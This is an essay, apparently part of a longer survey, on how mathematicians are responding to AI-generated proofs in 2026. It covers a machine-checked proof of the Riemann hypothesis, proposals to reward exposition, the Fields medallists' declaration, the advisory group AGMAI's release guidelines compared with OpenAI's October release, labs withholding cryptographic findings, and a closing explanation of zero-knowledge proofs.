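Jordan Ellenberg, a number theorist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, makes the strongest of these claims. A year before Alpöge's announcement, he said that a huge Lean proof would be "not a proof of the Riemann hypothesis" and that he wouldn't care that it existed. His reasoning, as Cutts reports it, is that the point of a proof is to produce understanding. But something can fail at its purpose and still be what it is, just as a lecture that nobody follows is still a lecture. Ellenberg's conclusion follows only if understanding is part of the definition of a proof. In that case, the same Lean code would become a proof once somebody understood it, even though the code hadn't changed.

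He would also be giving up a definition that mathematicians have long been proud of. In *Can AI truly prove anything?*, Nesterov (2026) recalls that mathematicians adopted the logicians' strict definition of proof, which he credits to David Hilbert, and boasted of its objectivity but never wrote their papers that way. Nesterov calls this "a convenient lie". By Hilbert's definition, the Lean code is plainly a proof. Nesterov also notes that people treat software more simply, since everyone calls a chess-playing neural network a program even though nobody can explain how it beats a grandmaster.

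Whether to accept the proof depends on who is accepting it and for what purpose. De Toffoli holds that a person who vouches for a new result must have an argument and be able to defend it. That would stop mathematicians from submitting, as their own work, proofs they can't explain. The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI) has likewise made it a norm that authors understand their papers. But De Toffoli also says that people can justifiably believe a theorem, and even know it, on someone else's word. On her premises, a reader has no reason to doubt the Riemann hypothesis or to avoid using it.

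The second position is most convincing when it concerns the value of proofs, as the arguments from Thurston and Rav do. In *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, Weatherall and Wolfson (2026) argue that correctness is neither necessary nor sufficient for a proof to have epistemic value, meaning that it is good at the jobs proofs do in mathematics. In *Epistemic Value of Proof*, apparently an earlier draft, they conclude that merely generating correct proofs "is not, in itself, a contribution to mathematics".

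That is too strong for the Riemann hypothesis, because so many other theorems already depended on it. Avigad (2026), in *Mathematical Understanding*, says more carefully that the goals of mathematics are not limited to making true statements. An unexplained proof establishes that a theorem is true but leaves the other goals unmet. Such a proof may have almost no value if few people would ever use the theorem, but for the Riemann hypothesis it would still have a good deal.

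### Long proofs by people

Mathematicians accepted the classification of finite simple groups although no one person understood all of it. A defender of the first position will ask why they shouldn't also accept an AI-produced proof that nobody understands.

De Toffoli answers that each part of the classification had somebody who understood it, so there was a specialist to ask when a doubt arose. The Riemann proof has no such group. Alpöge, who worked on it with Claude, may be able to explain some of the argument, but he says the model "far outpaced" him towards the end. The difference is real but a matter of degree, because few specialists understood the classification and its proof had a gap for a long time.

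Shinichi Mochizuki's work on the abc conjecture, a problem about adding whole numbers, shows what happens when a human proof lacks such a group. He posted his argument in 2012. Many mathematicians now think it has serious gaps, while his supporters say the critics lack the training to follow it. Most number theorists do not treat the conjecture as proved.

Past practice doesn't settle whether mathematicians should reject a proof that they know is correct but can't understand, because they had hardly ever faced one. Until recently, when they couldn't understand a proof, they also couldn't tell whether it was correct, so they had a good reason to hold back whatever they thought about understanding. With the Riemann proof, the check has removed doubts about correctness and left only the lack of understanding.

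### Mathematics with instruments

Cutts offers a position between the first two. She writes that mathematicians are used to being "telescope and astronomer in one", using their own minds both to make discoveries and to interpret them. AI separates the two jobs, and mathematics may come to look more like a natural science, in which people rely on instruments to establish facts and then try to explain them. She thinks anyone who trusts Lean as an instrument cannot deny that the Riemann proof is a proof.

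Natural scientists are comfortable with facts they can't explain. Physicists discovered superconductivity in 1911 and had no satisfactory theory of it until 1957. In between, they accepted that it happened but didn't think the subject was finished. Someone who took the same attitude to the Riemann hypothesis could agree with Hales that it is now reliable and with Buzzard that nobody knows why it is true.

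But the comparison understates what mathematicians have. The mathematical equivalent of an instrument reading would be something like the calculations that, by 2004, had confirmed the Riemann hypothesis in its first ten trillion cases. Those calculations left infinitely many cases unchecked, whereas the Lean proof covers them all. Anyone can also inspect any line of the Lean file, which is a kind of direct access that astronomers don't have to the inside of a star.

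The comparison also involves a loss that would trouble De Toffoli and Duede more than it does Cutts. Astronomers have always had to trust their telescopes, but mathematicians could believe that, given enough time, they could check any theorem for themselves. Few of them ever did this for more than a small part of what they used, but a mathematician who accepts the Riemann hypothesis only because Lean has checked the proof can't, for now, do it even in principle.

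## Third position: accept the result now and reward the work of explaining it

On this view, mathematicians can start using a theorem as soon as a machine has established that it is true. Working out why it is true is a separate job, which people do afterwards. The profession has usually treated that job as less important than finding proofs, and supporters of this position want it to count for much more when universities hire and promote.

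The best-known supporter is Terence Tao, a Fields medallist at the University of California, Los Angeles, who lectured on the subject at the International Congress of Mathematicians in July 2026. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, an essay based on the lecture, Tao (2026) supposes for the sake of argument that AI will soon do a reasonable share of research mathematics, and asks what mathematicians want from research.

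### Why being first should count for less

Mathematicians want to solve problems, develop theories, train students and understand the world. In the past, progress on one goal usually brought progress on the others. Someone working on a hard problem might invent a technique that other researchers would adopt and teach to their students. The profession could therefore use solved problems as a rough measure of progress on its other goals.

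Tao thinks AI is likely to break this link. He cites Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." A company that aims only to solve problems can get the solutions without producing the technique, the researchers or the students.

He then works out what a better target would be. If mathematicians wanted only as many solutions as possible, they would get a great many wrong ones, so somebody has to verify them. A verified proof may still be one that nobody understands, so somebody has to write it up clearly. And a clear paper achieves little if nobody absorbs it. Tao ends up with five stages:

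1. **Generation:** somebody finds a proof.
2. **Verification:** a person or a machine confirms that it is correct.
3. **Exposition:** an author explains it so that other mathematicians can follow.
4. **Acceptance:** referees and readers judge the result, digest it and use it in their own work.
5. **Canonicalization:** the result enters the textbooks in its definitive form.

AI speeds up generation and verification most, so Tao expects proofs to pile up at the later stages, a condition he calls "proof indigestion". Journals, prizes and hiring criteria all date from a time when proofs were scarce. Tao wants the profession to put less emphasis on generating proofs, especially on being the first to solve a problem, and more on digestion (exposition, refereeing, publication and canonicalization). *AIM 2027 Vision for the Netherlands* (Brune and van Erven, 2026) sets out a draft national plan based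 on the same idea.

One of Tao's rules sounds more like the second position: "A proof that no human can properly explain should be viewed as incomplete". He applies it even to formally verified proofs. But in his scheme such a proof has passed verification and has three stages left, so nobody needs to doubt the theorem or wait to use it. He is stricter with authors, who he thinks should not publish a result unless they could give a clear, expert-level talk on it.

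### The right proof and the first proof

Tao defines canonicalization as the process in which mathematicians restate a result in its natural generality, give it "its right proof rather than its first proof", connect it to neighbouring results and add it to the standard toolkit. He considers this the slowest and most valuable stage.

The theorem that there is no general formula for solving equations of degree five is a good example. Paolo Ruffini published a proof of about 500 pages in 1799. Few of his contemporaries could follow it, and it had a gap. Niels Henrik Abel gave a far shorter proof in 1824. Students today usually learn neither proof, because Évariste Galois found a better approach. He described the symmetries among an equation's solutions and showed that those symmetries determine whether a formula exists. His theory covers equations of every degree, and the degree-five result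 follows from it fairly quickly. Galois died in 1832, but his work was not published until 1846 and took even longer to reach textbooks.

People outside mathematics mostly see theorems in this finished form. The Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026) reports Tao's remark that engineers and physicists won't dig through the latest papers in the *Annals of Mathematics*. Hales argues that science needs reliable theorems. Lean can make a theorem reliable within a day, but an engineer may not be able to use it until somebody rewrites it in a form engineers can read.

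### Giving credit for explanation

Some people on social media have accused mathematicians of making understanding the goal only after machines began proving theorems. In Xena's *To grieve, or not to grieve?* (2026), Buzzard replies that experts have known for decades that the best prize-winning results bring new understanding as well as a new theorem. He cites a complaint by Scholze about elliptic curves, whose "rank" measures how many independent rational solutions an equation has. When Noam Elkies and Zev Klagsbrun found a curve of rank 29, they also gave a geometric explanation. Newer curves of rank 30 and 31 came with only their equations, and Scholze said, "We didn't *learn* anything really."

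Buzzard is right about what mathematicians valued, but the critics have a point about rewards. Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, observes that the profession treats exposition as second-class work. Gowers spent about half his working time for five years editing *The Princeton Companion to Mathematics*, a much-admired guide to the subject, and has said he probably wouldn't have been offered the job without his Fields Medal. Sanderson, who makes mathematics videos for a living and admits to a bias, wants academic credit for "motivated explanations", which answer "how would you think of that?" Unlike a proof, such an explanation can begin with a natural idea that turns out to be wrong, and it introduces a definition only once the reader can see why it is needed.

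AI also creates a practical problem for hiring. Baker (2026), in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, agrees with the emerging view that journals should judge the mathematics and not how much of it came from a model. But hiring and tenure committees have long used publications in good journals as evidence of a person's ability, so if the journals don't separate human contributions from AI ones, the committees will have to.

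Thirty-two mathematicians from universities, government and industry discussed this problem at Harvard on 22–23 October 2026. In Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), they recommend that mathematicians stop placing the most value on the first demonstration of a result, particularly when anyone could get the argument from an AI with little work. They call turning a verified AI proof of a significant result into readable mathematics "an important contribution to the advancement of mathematical knowledge". They also want credit for formalization, for new questions and conjectures, and for maintaining shared resources. They say a mathematician who has made partial progress on a problem should still get credit for the expertise gained, even if an AI then produces overlapping work.

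The group wants departments to include these contributions in their hiring and promotion criteria. Applicants might submit explanatory videos, statements about communication, or samples of exposition for different audiences. Recommendation letters should cover the same range of work. During the transition, departments might accept research statements that don't mention future plans, presumably because an applicant can no longer tell which problems will still be open. The group also suggests that a paper using a theorem cite whichever source will help the reader most. If mathematicians did this, a good explanation could receive the citations that now go to the first proof.

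These are sensible changes, and a department could make most of them on its own. Judging the new work would be harder. A committee can find out whether somebody has proved a theorem, but as Sanderson says, "There will never be Lean for motivated explanations." His own test is whether the reader can see where each new idea in an explanation came from. Two readers might disagree about that, but committees already make equally subjective judgements about whether a theorem is interesting.

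### From 17 million lines to 76,000

The third position would be of little use if nobody could understand AI proofs. The Riemann proof is the hardest test so far of whether people can. Alpöge predicted in his announcement that the argument would be "massively simplified, likely immediately", and promised to do his best to understand it and explain it to others.

Volunteers tried simply trimming the code. Only one of its more than 175,000 files contained any comments, according to Jay (2026) in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, an article from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. Deleting everything the final theorems never used would have removed only about 8% of the code, and the volunteers never got the trimmed version to compile.

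A complete rewrite worked much better. On 25 November, five days after the original release, Luke Sernau of Anthropic posted a version that he had produced with colleagues and Claude. It has about 76,000 lines, less than a sixth as many as Hales's formal proof of the Kepler conjecture. Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, checked it the next day. He reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that it proves exactly the same five theorems as the original and that six kernels accepted it.

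The length of the first version was therefore a poor guide to how much mathematics the proof needs. Cutts estimated that one person would take 13 years to read the original. At the same speed, the compact version would take about three weeks. But a shorter proof isn't necessarily clearer, and Sernau's team also released an edition for human readers, with documentation and a guide, that is about four times as long as the compact one.

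### What people could follow by early December

Explanations in ordinary mathematical language began to appear within days, and they agree about where the difficulty lies. The Riemann hypothesis concerns the points where a certain function, the zeta function, equals zero. It says that all of these zeros, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single vertical line. Naskręcki (2026), in *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, breaks the argument into three steps:

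1. Certain sums over the prime numbers stay below a ceiling throughout some very long ranges, and there are such ranges as far out as anyone cares to look.
2. A zero to the right of the line would eventually push one of these sums through the ceiling, so there are no zeros there.
3. The zeros are symmetric about the line, so there are none to the left either.

A trained number theorist can follow the reasoning about the zeros. Nearly all the difficulty is in proving that the ceiling holds. That proof uses very long chains of "theta lifts", which turn one highly symmetric function into another. Alpöge says Claude suggested how long the chains should be.

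Rubinstein's own guide, written with the help of three AI systems, had reached 265 pages by 22 November. It shows how the Riemann hypothesis follows from the ceiling, but it reduces the ceiling to thirteen further hypotheses and does not fully prove any of them. On 2 December, Holtz (2026) gave a much shorter derivation in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, building on both Sernau's rewrite and Rubinstein's guide. She also left the key arithmetic bound unproved. Readers of these accounts can learn why the ceiling implies the Riemann hypothesis, but they have to rely on Lean for the proof of the ceiling.

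That is fast progress for twelve days, and it came partly from people who were not involved in the original proof. But it is still a long way from canonicalization. Nobody has yet found an idea like Galois's that would make the ceiling look natural.

### Who will do the work, and who will pay

The Riemann hypothesis is an unusual case because it is famous and because Anthropic had its own staff work on the shorter version. Few of the manuscripts in the October release will attract that much effort.

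Calegari (2026), in *Mathematics has changed. Let's act like it*, treats the classification of finite simple groups as a warning. After Gorenstein announced that it was finished, many mathematicians lost interest in the subject, although good questions remained. The October papers, which Calegari calls "atrociously written", could have the same effect on other fields. He wants people to rewrite their proofs, as Gorenstein, Lyons and Solomon set out to do for the classification. He admits that this would be "a fairly thankless task" if it were all that mathematicians had left to do, so he also wants them to use the new results as a starting point for further research. He wants departments to offer jobs to people who do this.

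There is some evidence that people will work on results they had no part in. *Formal Proof of an Anisotropic Calderón Uniqueness Theorem* (2026) lists about ten people who formalized, refined or extended results from the October release. Two of them independently extended OpenAI's bound on the number of operations needed to multiply matrices from the complex numbers to other number systems. But half of the people listed chose the same topic, a partial result towards the Riemann hypothesis, which the full proof superseded six weeks later. All of this work was in Lean, so it is stronger evidence that people will build on the results than that they will explain them.

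An earlier case is more encouraging. In August 2026 Alpöge and a co-author proved that more than two thirds of the zeta function's zeros lie on the line and are "simple" (not repeated). *Nontrivial Zeros of the Riemann Zeta Function and Its Derivative* (2026) cites a post in which Anthropic credited Claude with the improvement. By September another mathematician, Lamzouri, had posted a new proof of the theorem. A further paper in October improved the figure slightly, according to *Simple zeros of the Riemann zeta-function* (2026).

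Funding the work of explanation is a harder problem. Tao notes that editors and referees already do their part voluntarily and largely without credit. AGMAI has asked the AI laboratories to help fund the work. Universities are probably a more dependable source, because they already pay mathematicians' salaries and can decide what those salaries are for. Calegari similarly says that mathematicians have much more control over hiring than over "the behavior of trillion-dollar companies".

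Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026) argue in *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* that the personal stakes are highest for people at the start of their careers. A postdoc who spends two years explaining somebody else's theorem risks finding that hiring committees don't value the work. So far, the Harvard group has only recommended that committees value it.

### Whether AI can do the explaining too

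AI already does a good deal of this work. Claude helped shorten the Riemann proof, and Rubinstein used Claude, Codex and Gemini to write his guide. But Tao calls AI's record on exposition "decidedly mixed". Models write clean sentences, but they often dwell on trivial points and explain the new idea too briefly.

He also worries that as AI writing improves, a very polished text might make every step look equally easy. When people write up a proof, they tend to show which parts they found difficult, perhaps through an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, and readers learn where to slow down. As a young man, Tao covered a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain with frustrated notes, but he learned how Bourgain thought by struggling through such papers.

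Dong, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *A Modern Reorganization of Mathematics*, are more hopeful. They think AI proofs are painful to read because every step is correct but the reader has no sense of the motivation. Their example is that the variance of the sum of two independent quantities is the sum of their variances. The proof is easy to write down, but mathematicians are guided by the resemblance to Pythagoras' theorem. The group's prototype website presents a proof of the Weil conjectures, which are results about counting solutions to equations, in several layers, so a reader can begin with the analogies and go into as much detail as they like. The group expects AI to fill in most of the detail, which would leave people more time for the ideas.

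If AI does become good at explanation, the third position will face the problem it was meant to solve. Applicants would use models to write the explanations that committees reward, and committees would learn as little about an applicant from a well-written explanation as they do now from a proof. In *Mathematics of the Future*, Etingof and Gerovitch (2026) propose relying less on papers and more on talks, discussion and oral examination. (Etingof has consulted part-time for Anthropic since July.) Committees would then judge whether the applicant understands the mathematics, whoever or whatever wrote the explanation. This would take more of their time than counting papers, and the Harvard group concedes that many of its proposals may also add to the burden on faculty for a while.

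## Fourth position: laboratories should not use closed models this way, or should release results on the community's terms

People who hold this view make demands of the companies that produce AI proofs rather than the mathematicians who receive them. In the strict version, a company should not try to solve mathematicians' open problems with a closed model, meaning one that only its own staff can use or inspect. The milder version assumes that companies will do so anyway and sets conditions for how they publish the results. Many mathematicians hold both versions because they want the practice to end and the results to be published properly until it does.

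### Access, marketing and unpaid checking

Mathematicians worried about access to AI before it had solved the most famous problems. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) was published on 2 June, endorsed by the International Mathematical Union, the main worldwide body for mathematics. As quoted on the blog New Savanna (2026), the declaration warns that when technology companies take part in research, people will choose questions because AI handles them well rather than because the answers would deepen understanding. Researchers who avoid the technology, or can't get it, would then be at a disadvantage.

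Closed models make the disadvantage worse, because nobody outside the company can pay to use them. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) quotes AGMAI's warning that the practice "risks creating a two-tier system where labs outrun the rest of the field". Many departments could have paid for the computing behind most of the October results if OpenAI had let them use the model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), an analysis of the release, puts the computing cost of an average result at very roughly $100 to $1,000. Navier–Stokes was an exception, because OpenAI spent millions of dollars of computing on it, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026).

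Mathematicians can check a Lean proof without the model, but TechSpot also reports that some doubt they can build on the results without it. Suppose a number theorist wants to know whether the method in one of the October papers also works on a related problem. Someone at OpenAI can ask the model that afternoon, while the number theorist must first work through a paper that no person wrote.

The complaint about marketing concerns the companies' motives. Michael Harris of Columbia University, one of the Leiden authors, described "a competition to the death on the part of the main labs", in which they use mathematics to attract investors. The Star's *Mathematicians say 'don't believe hype' on AI capabilities* (2026) notes that SpaceX and Anthropic were moving towards stock market listings at the time. A company's motives can affect which problems it chooses, how hastily it announces a solution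 and whether it mentions the problems its model failed to solve, though they don't affect whether its theorem is true.

Laboratories also leave the work of checking to other people. Ilka Agricola, who chairs the International Mathematical Union's committee on publishing, told Scientific American that AI can be very helpful, but that this benefit is "kind of getting small compared to the huge mess around it". Journal editors receive more AI proofs than they can vet. After the October release, Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026) observed that the work of checking was falling to everyone except OpenAI. If a specialist spent only one week on each of the 722 manuscripts, the reading would take nearly 14 years. By Leech and colleagues' figures, the computing for all the successful results cost between $37,000 and $372,000, excluding failed attempts.

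### The Fields medallists' declaration

Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, including Deligne, Scholze, Hairer and Tao, published the best-known statement of these complaints on 11 September 2026, three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result. Maryna Viazovska also signed it. In March, an AI had formalized her work with colleagues on sphere packing in 24 dimensions. The statement, which Tao (2026) also posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, grew out of a week of discussion among the medallists. Tao regretted that they had not consulted more widely, as the Leiden authors had, but they thought the matter was too urgent.

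The medallists argue that the goals of the AI companies and of mathematicians are "severely misaligned". Companies treat famous problems as a benchmark, while mathematicians have treated them as landmarks because, until now, a solution was a sure sign of new ideas, which other people would then discuss, simplify and eventually put into textbooks. The medallists therefore see solving problems as "only a tool and proxy" for understanding, and warn that mass-producing true-or-false answers "could destroy fertile ground instead of breathing life into new ideas".

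The medallists object more specifically to companies' rushed announcements of results, which leave no time to write the argument up properly, isolate what is new in it or cite earlier work. They say this raises serious questions of attribution and plagiarism. They add that an idea from an AI will never become fully alive unless willing mathematicians develop it and pass it on. They still think AI could speed up real mathematical study, and they present their own trouble as an early case of what other professions will face.

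More than 7,200 people had signed the declaration by 16 September, and nearly 8,000 by the 22nd. It contains almost no demands. It ends by calling on mathematicians, companies and society to address the issues urgently, without asking for any specific action.

In one of Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, attacked the claim that corporations have different goals from mathematicians, replying "Well, of course". He agreed that understanding matters more than results, but pointed out that mathematicians had built a profession that hires people by their publication lists. He wrote that it would be strange to reward output for decades and then blame machines for producing it efficiently. Pachter (2026) made a similar objection in *Align AI and Mathematics—to Something Else*. The medallists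 call students and ideas their profession's most precious resources, but Pachter doesn't think the profession has nurtured either well.

Both critics are right about the profession, and their point strengthens the case for changing how departments hire. But it does little to excuse the companies, because publishing a proof without citing the work it relies on is no more acceptable when hiring committees overvalue papers.

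Gowers, who also has a Fields Medal, declined to sign for a different reason. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (Gowers, 2026), he agrees that mathematics is in crisis and that people learn a great deal from working on a problem whether or not they solve it. But he thinks mathematicians lie on a spectrum between those who solve problems to understand and those who, like him, want understanding mainly because it helps them solve problems. He didn't want to tell the second group that their temperament was wrong. Gowers has had early access to some of OpenAI's models, usually a few days before release, and free use of its Pro models, but the company has never paid him.

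### How AGMAI came about

The specific demands came from a smaller group. OpenAI approached several mathematicians about forming an external advisory board. The mathematicians agreed with the company to set up an independent body instead, and invited others to join. AGMAI's *Announcing the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 21 September, lists nine members: François Charles, Camillo De Lellis, Gowers, Hairer, Nikhil Srivastava, Ulrike Tillmann, Ravi Vakil, Edward Witten and Melanie Matchett Wood. They take no payment, publish their recommendations and have no power over any company's decisions. Wood told The Harvard Crimson, in *Harvard Math Professor Joins Independent Group Advising AI Companies on Research Standards* (2026), that the group would advise any AI company that wanted advice.

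On the same day, OpenAI disclosed in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that a model it had begun training on 28 August had already resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems. The group's urgent first task was to advise the company on how to release the solutions. *OpenAI створює консультативну групу з математики* (Сизов, 2026) reports that OpenAI said the group would not be responsible for advising it on the pace of its internal work.

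Many mathematicians suspected that OpenAI had created AGMAI for publicity. The next day Hairer, who had signed the medallists' declaration, answered them in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* (Hairer, 2026). He wrote that OpenAI's response to the declaration had led the group to form, but that the company had not contacted all nine members and nobody outside the group took part in its conversations. The Institute for Advanced Study supplied legal, technical and communications help. Apart from ordinary confidentiality, no member had signed anything that limited what they could say in public or whom they could consult.

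Hairer acknowledged that nine people could not represent a profession with such varied opinions, that companies could ignore them, and that OpenAI's publicity department would probably spin whatever the group wrote. He joined anyway, mainly because mathematicians had been complaining about the companies' "abject levels of scholarship", and he didn't see how they could go on complaining if they refused to explain what good scholarship would look like. He also thought a refusal would have let OpenAI portray mathematicians as out-of-touch luddites.

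Under his post, the mathematician Jérôme Buzzi questioned whether the advice was useful, since a company that cared about academic standards could have hired academics to help it meet them. Hairer answers the charge that OpenAI controlled the group, but his account can't settle Buzzi's objection, which depends on what the company did with the advice.

### What AGMAI asked for

AGMAI surveyed mathematicians about the unreleased results and received more than 600 replies. "A clear plurality" of respondents supported its recommendations, which it published on 29 September as *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026). A plurality can be less than half, and mathematicians with the strongest opinions were probably the most likely to reply.

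The document opens with the strict version of the fourth position. Some laboratories were testing advanced problems on models that other scientists could not use, and the group wrote, "we ask them to stop". The rest of the document gives advice for companies that continue the practice.

The advice depends on whether anyone understands the result. If a mathematician fully understands a paper and takes responsibility for it, the usual customs apply: that person posts a preprint, submits the paper to a journal and gives talks about it. If nobody understands it, including the people who prompted the model, the company takes on extra duties:

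1. **Search the literature.** The company should look for earlier papers containing any of the ideas in the proof and cite them, even if its model found those ideas independently.
2. **Make the proof readable.** It should have a model rewrite the proof as a conventional paper, with a friendly introduction, precise statements and standard terminology. If models can't yet do this well, the company should still do the best it can.
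3. **Use a neutral repository.** No AI laboratory should control the site. Each paper should have a permanent identifier and a record of later changes, and preferably a place for comments.
4. **Explain how the model did it.** The company should publish the model's name, the prompts, at least a summary of its reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost of the computing.
5. **Formalize as much as possible.** Where this would cause an unacceptable delay, the paper should state clearly which parts have been checked and which have not.
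6. **Report the failures.** A company releasing many results at once should explain how it chose the problems, and how many of similar difficulty its model tried and failed to solve.
7. **Pay for understanding.** It should fund the work of explaining its results, in proportion to their importance and complexity, and existing nonprofit institutions should decide who gets the money.

The number of failures matters because readers can learn almost nothing about a model's ability from a list of the problems it solved. A press release could use the same words for a model that solves 100 problems out of 110 and one that solves 100 out of 10,000, although they are very different tools.

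The rule about nonprofits protects the group's principle that mathematicians, not companies, should direct how people come to understand the results. If OpenAI chose whom to fund, it could pay people to study its most impressive theorems rather than the ones that matter more to mathematics.

### What OpenAI supplied in October

OpenAI published its manuscripts a week later and wrote that it had "drawn on" AGMAI's advice. The table compares the release with AGMAI's requests, using OpenAI's post and the accounts by Constantin, Signal Desk, and Leech and colleagues.

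| AGMAI's request | The October release |
|---|---|
| Stop testing advanced problems on closed models | OpenAI declined |
| Search the literature and cite related ideas | OpenAI promised better citations in future releases |
| Rewrite each proof as a readable paper | Every result came as a manuscript, and a person edited one of them for readability; OpenAI promised better exposition in future |
| Use a repository that no laboratory controls | OpenAI used its own GitHub repository, but said it was looking into sites that mathematicians would host |
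| Record changes and make papers citable | Every earlier version stays public, and each paper has its own citation block |
| Name the model | OpenAI called it "an internal frontier model" |
| Publish the prompts | Ten results |
| Summarize the reasoning | The same ten results |
| Give the time and cost of computing | An average for the whole release: about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing per result |
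| Formalize as far as possible | 300 of the 719 manuscripts left after three withdrawals, or about 42% (other counts are slightly higher) |
| Report how many problems the model failed to solve | About 4,000 problems attempted, with 372 groups of results |
| Fund human understanding | OpenAI promised money for workshops, conferences and special programmes |

Reporting the number of failures counts most in OpenAI's favor, because that number makes the company look worse. The model produced something publishable on 372 problems, about one in eleven. By Leech and colleagues' count, OpenAI claimed full solutions for only 63% of those, so the rate for complete solutions is closer to one in seventeen. An earlier OpenAI announcement gave a success rate of 45%, presumably on a different set of problems. The new figures give anyone who relied on that rate a much better idea of what the model can do.

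The worst omission is most of the prompts. OpenAI told Scientific American that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, so it must have had hundreds of short texts on file, but it published ten. A company that received its instructions on 29 September could reasonably say a week was too short for a literature search or a formalization, but these prompts were already written. OpenAI may have had commercial reasons for keeping the rest. Without them, outsiders can't tell how much help the model received on the other 362 results, for example whether a prompt suggested which method to try.

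The reasoning summaries have the same gap. Leech and colleagues object that OpenAI calls them "reasoning traces" when they are compressed accounts of what the model did.

OpenAI mostly met the technical requests, but it met the requests for openness about its methods for only a small fraction of the results. The funding is still a promise. Its value will depend on the amount and on whether OpenAI or an independent institution decides who receives it.

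The day after the release, the Association for Human Mathematics, a campaigning group, called it "not a demonstration of scholarship, but a demonstration of power" and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI (AHM, 2026). It also accused the company of claiming legitimacy from AGMAI while ignoring the first thing AGMAI had asked for. Hairer had accepted this risk in September. AGMAI's detailed advice on how to release results gave OpenAI something it could partly follow, which made it easier for the company to ignore AGMAI's request to stop.

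### Reasons for going ahead

OpenAI's defence, as TechSpot reports it, is that trying its unreleased models on scientific problems, including mathematical ones, helps it build better research tools sooner. A developer does need to know what a model can do before releasing it, and once models can solve most problems with known answers, open problems are the obvious next test. OpenAI also says it is working on a responsible release of the model, which would end the unequal access in this case. The need to test models is a reason to use some open problems, but it doesn't explain why the test needed about 4,000 of them, or why OpenAI could not have agreed on a list with the people working on them.

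Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, offered a broader defence in the other response that Proofs and Prompts published. He argues that what counts as understanding, and even as a proof, has changed before, and that mathematicians already rely on theorems they haven't fully understood. He compares famous problems to finding longitude at sea, which once took great ingenuity and brought great rewards but is now done for everybody by satellite navigation. He thinks it would itself be a discovery if famous problems turned out to be easy for a machine with enough computing power.

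Nguyen works for one of the competing companies, though his argument doesn't depend on that. It is a good answer to people who think machine-made theorems have no value, but his comparison with satellite navigation doesn't fit closed models, because anyone with a phone can use satellite navigation, while in October nobody outside OpenAI could use the model that wrote the papers.

The best argument for releasing results early is that mathematicians need to know which problems have been solved. This argument applies only once the results exist, and AGMAI accepts it in its first principle, which is that laboratories should publish significant results responsibly and "as soon as possible". Between 21 September and 6 October, mathematicians knew that OpenAI had solved more than 100 open problems but had no list of them. A doctoral student in the third year of work on one of those problems could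 not know whether to carry on. A long delay to improve the writing would have prolonged that uncertainty. AGMAI recommends publishing quickly, labelling what is unchecked and paying for improvements afterwards.

The request to stop has not succeeded. OpenAI refused it openly, and Anthropic's December counterexample to the invariant subspace problem also came from an internal model.

### Results that a company withholds for safety

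All of AGMAI's conditions assume that the company is willing to publish. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI issued a joint statement about results they were not willing to publish. While testing unreleased models, each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer American standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies brought forward their own switch to those standards to the first half of 2027.

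It is hard to fault them for withholding the methods. Unlike a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which harms nobody, a published weakness in a cipher helps anyone who wants to read other people's messages, and organizations need months or years to replace their systems. Security researchers have long done something similar, telling the maker of a faulty program privately and publishing after the maker has had time to repair it.

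The episode also counts against the strict version of the fourth position. If the companies had stopped giving advanced mathematics to closed models, they might have released these models without knowing what they could do, and a customer might have found the weaknesses first. Companies have good reason to test a model on mathematics that bears on security before the public can use it. That reason doesn't apply to most of the October problems, although the boundary isn't sharp, since much of modern cryptography rests on number theory.

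Withholding results forces outsiders to trust two companies that compete for investors and benefit from seeming powerful. In this case Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US had briefed, offered some reassurance. It confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in current use, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. But the public still didn't know which algorithms. Such a vague announcement also does harm, because people will guess. Bitcoin's price fell sharply, and the Financial Times reported that the findings did not break RSA-2048, a standard used in online finance.

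### Proving that a result exists without disclosing it

Mathematicians have long had ways to show that they know a secret without telling it. In 1535 Niccolò Tartaglia showed that he could solve cubic equations by solving thirty problems a rival set him, without disclosing his method. In the 1980s cryptographers made this idea precise with the zero-knowledge proof, a procedure that convinces someone a claim is true and reveals nothing else.

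The standard example uses a map. Suppose a company knows how to colour a complicated map with only three colours so that no two neighbouring regions match. (Four colours always suffice, but three often do not, and it can be very hard to find out.) The company wants to convince a checker that it has such a colouring without revealing it:

1. The company swaps its three colours around at random, so that red might become blue, colours the map accordingly and covers every region.
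2. The checker picks any one border.
3. The company uncovers the two regions on either side of it, and the checker confirms that their colours differ.
4. They cover the map again and repeat the process many times, with a new random swap each time.

If the company is bluffing, at least one border is wrong in every round. On a map with 100 borders, the checker has at least a 1% chance of choosing a wrong one each time, so the chance that a bluff survives 2,000 rounds is at most about one in 500 million. The checker learns nothing about the colouring, because each round shows only two different colours, chosen at random.

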